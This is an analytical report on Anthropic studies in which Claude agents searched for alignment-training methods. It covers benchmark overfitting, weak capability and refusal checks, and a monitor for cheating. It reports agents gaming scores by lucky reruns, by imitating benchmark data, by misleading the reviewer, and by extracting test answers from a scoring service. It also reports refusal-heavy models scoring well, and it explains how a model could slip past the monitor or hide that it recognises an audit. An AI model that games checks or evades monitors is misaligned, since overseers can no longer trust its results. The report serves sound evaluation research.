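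Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents made about 150 attempts per failure, while the human researchers could not see a score and try again. They see it as evidence for dividing the work so that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

Anthropic's summary of the study reports that the agents scored 85% on deception, averaged over their best methods from several runs, and humans scored 20%, averaged over all six of their proposals. This comparison favors the agents because it leaves out their weaker methods. The summary puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at 20%. A fairer test would give people the same leaderboard and number of attempts as the agents.

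In another experiment, 30 runs started from a human idea and 30 from an idea the agents chose, and the two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But all the agents had read the same survey of published work and relied heavily on it. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how agents would do on a problem with no literature to draw on.

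### Optimising one benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested whether the agents needed several benchmarks by having one team optimise for a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the team hadn't used, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means that the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

They repeated the test with three teams of eight agents, each optimising a different jailbreak benchmark. In the three teams, the median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the team's own benchmark. On the measures that each team hadn't optimised, the winning methods changed the results by an average of less than 0.03 in either direction.

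Methods scored on a single benchmark could also improve their score by refusing more requests of every kind. On HarmBench, one of the three benchmarks, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for methods that passed. Some of the rejected models answered only 6% of harmless requests.

As with the maze agent, one score can't distinguish a model that recognises a benchmark's style of attack from one that resists attacks in general. More varied benchmarks can, but people have to supply the variety. Chen and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would produce improvements that carry over, and they recommend using as many as possible.

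### Changing the loss or the data

The agents normally chose both a loss and a dataset. To separate the effects, Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search with some of these choices removed:

| What the agents could use | Largest gap closed |
|---|---|
| Any loss and any permitted data | 26.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning plus a KL term, any permitted data | 18.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% |
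| Ordinary fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of given answers. The KL term also pulls the model's predicted probabilities towards those of a frozen copy of itself. For example, the frozen copy can answer a neutrally worded question while the model in training answers the same question from a user who has stated a wrong belief. Most of the remaining difference probably came from activation steering, in which the agents pushed the frozen copy's internal states away from sycophancy to make it a better teacher.

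This evidence suggests that choosing data alone, as DataRater and SEAL do, would have achieved little. But each row is one run on one small model, and Chen and colleagues didn't check these methods on the hidden benchmark or in Petri. Results also varied widely between benchmarks, which the overall scores don't show. The unrestricted winner closed 68% of the gap on one sycophancy benchmark and 33% on another, which implies less than 10% on the third.

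### What the capability check let through

A model can become safer and less useful at the same time, so the capability check tests each trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts from IFEval, which measures whether a model follows precise instructions. A method fails if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these three tests lies entirely below the untrained model's.

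All ten winning methods passed the capability check, but IFEval scores fell with every one. The drops were 9.5 to 12 points for the methods targeting prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. The winning method for reward hacking also lost 10 points on the mathematics problems. Chen and colleagues state that the check catches only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, so it rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in its summary that the fixes improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities", which these results don't support.

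The check is weak because it requires that two intervals not overlap. If a model follows 75% of 200 prompts before training, its interval extends about 6 points either way. The trained model's interval is slightly wider, so the check detects only drops of about 13 points or more. A direct test of the difference would detect a drop of about 9 points, and comparing the two models prompt by prompt would probably detect smaller drops.

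Instruction-following fell in all ten runs. If training had no effect on it and the runs were independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,000. The runs weren't fully independent, because several used the same starting model, but luck is still a poor explanation. The agents had no reason to avoid a decline that the check would miss, so a search for the highest safety score could use up most of the permitted drop.

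### Ten failures at once

Fixing one failure can make another worse, so Chen and colleagues also ran two searches against ten kinds of harm at once. Twelve Opus 4.8 agents spent a week on each of two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, this time optimising Petri scores directly. The average score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for GLM and from 6.54 to 4.30 for Qwen, and both models improved on all ten harms.

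With ten harms, an ordinary geometric mean would often be zero, so the researchers changed the formula to

(number of harms that improve / 10) × (geometric mean of the gaps closed on those harms).

Under this formula, a method can score lower for making a small improvement on one harm than for making none. If it closes half the gap on nine harms and 1% on the tenth, it scores 0.34. If it makes no progress on the tenth, it scores 0.45, because the small gain no longer lowers the mean. In general, an improvement on one harm lowers the score if it is less than about 35% of the geometric mean of the other nine.

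The winner for GLM-4-32B came close to this point. It closed only 9.4% of the gap on helping users cause harm and scored 21.6% overall. With no progress on that harm, it would still have scored 21.4%. This harm also got worse more often than any other, in 135 of 340 submissions. A separate rule rejected methods that made any harm significantly worse, but it gave agents almost no reason to make small gains on the hardest one.

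The researchers added checks for three other ways to get a good score without becoming safer:

- A model that produces nonsense gives the judge nothing harmful to find.
- A model that recognises the audit might behave well only during it.
- A model that refuses everything will refuse harmful requests too.

The second check relies on what the model writes, so a model that recognised the audit without mentioning it would pass. Nothing suggests that these models did so, but the check would work poorly on a more capable model.

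Most rejections were for excessive refusal, including 69 of 73 for GLM-4-32B. The highest-scoring model in that run reached 48.0%, more than twice the winner's score, and did better than the winner on nine of the ten harms. But the judge gave it 1.87 for refusing harmless requests, on a scale where 1 means no unjustified refusals. The untrained model scored 1.01.

Both winners barely passed the refusal check, which compares the lower end of a model's confidence interval with a limit set from the untrained model. For GLM-4-32B, both numbers were 1.024. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the lower end was 1.004 and the limit was 1.005. Both winners had higher average refusal scores than their starting models and passed only because the measurements were uncertain. As with the bank that tested many loan models, some submissions may pass by luck, so the winners should be retested on fresh harmless requests.

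### Claude Sonnet 5 trains a stronger model

In the main experiments, a strong model improved weak ones. Chen and colleagues also tried the reverse and had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This version had received some initial training on data relevant to alignment, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method.

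Sonnet 5 tested over 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best dataset closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The best dataset had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data. Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

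That comparison is misleading because the two procedures had different aims. Sonnet 5 optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the 65% figure, while a released model also has to behave well in many situations that the audit doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues caution that the result doesn't directly apply to alignment overall. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which frontier models usually undergo.

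The two models were also close in ability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could align a much stronger successor. It also makes the sycophancy experiment, in which changing only the data achieved almost nothing, harder to interpret. A large model that has already had some alignment training may need only a few suitable examples, but nobody has tested this explanation here.

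### How often the agents cheated

After each run, a monitor searched the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, for cheating. Opus 4.8 then reviewed every suspicious case. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Chen and colleagues counted attempts whether or not they succeeded, and some fell into more than one category:

| Kind of cheating | Cases | Share of the 39 |
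|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score | 26 | 67% |
| Making training data that imitates a benchmark | 10 | 26% |
| Misleading the reviewer about a forbidden plan | 8 | 21% |

Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. None became a method the study reports as its result.

The true rate could be higher, because the monitor can detect only cheating that leaves evidence in the records. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and an agent that tried harder might leave less evidence in its reasoning. The agents and the reviewer were also the same model, so they may have failed to notice the same problems. Planting known cases of cheating in the records would show how many the monitor misses.

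The ban on reruns also removes only part of the luck. An agent can make a trivial change to a method and submit it again, which counts as ordinary research but draws another score from nearly the same distribution. The hidden benchmark and the Petri audits protect against this better than the ban does, because agents never receive those scores and so can't keep resubmitting until they get a high one.

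### An earlier study with more gaming

Gaming was a much bigger problem in an earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026). Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's judgements as guidance. This setup stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer.

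The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

(strong model's result − weak model's result) / (result with correct labels − weak model's result).

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a strong model that reaches 75% scores 0.75, because it has closed three quarters of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

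The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the researchers acknowledge that the test set was effectively a validation set. The agents exploited this by keeping lucky random seeds and extracting test answers from the scoring service. They also found accidental patterns in the mathematics and coding data that correlated with correct labels. On coding, they obtained labels without using either model. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of this, and the agents found new ways to game the score after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten over hundreds of hours. The study doesn't report how often the agents gamed the score, so its results can't be compared directly with the 2.4%.

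The later study closed some of these routes by having agents submit a trained model instead of predictions and giving them only overall scores, which makes it much harder to work out individual answers. But Wen and colleagues found that, on mathematics and coding, methods that exploited accidental patterns also did well on harder test problems from similar sources. A hidden benchmark in the later study that was drawn from the same collection as a visible one, such as the power-seeking games, could therefore fail to reveal a shortcut.

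Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods from the chat task on mathematics and coding data. The best method worked on both. The second worked on mathematics but failed on coding, where the strong model's own first guesses, which the method relied on, were much worse. They also adapted one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they drew out the larger model's judgements poorly, but also conclude that the agents' methods tend to depend on features of the data and models used in the search.
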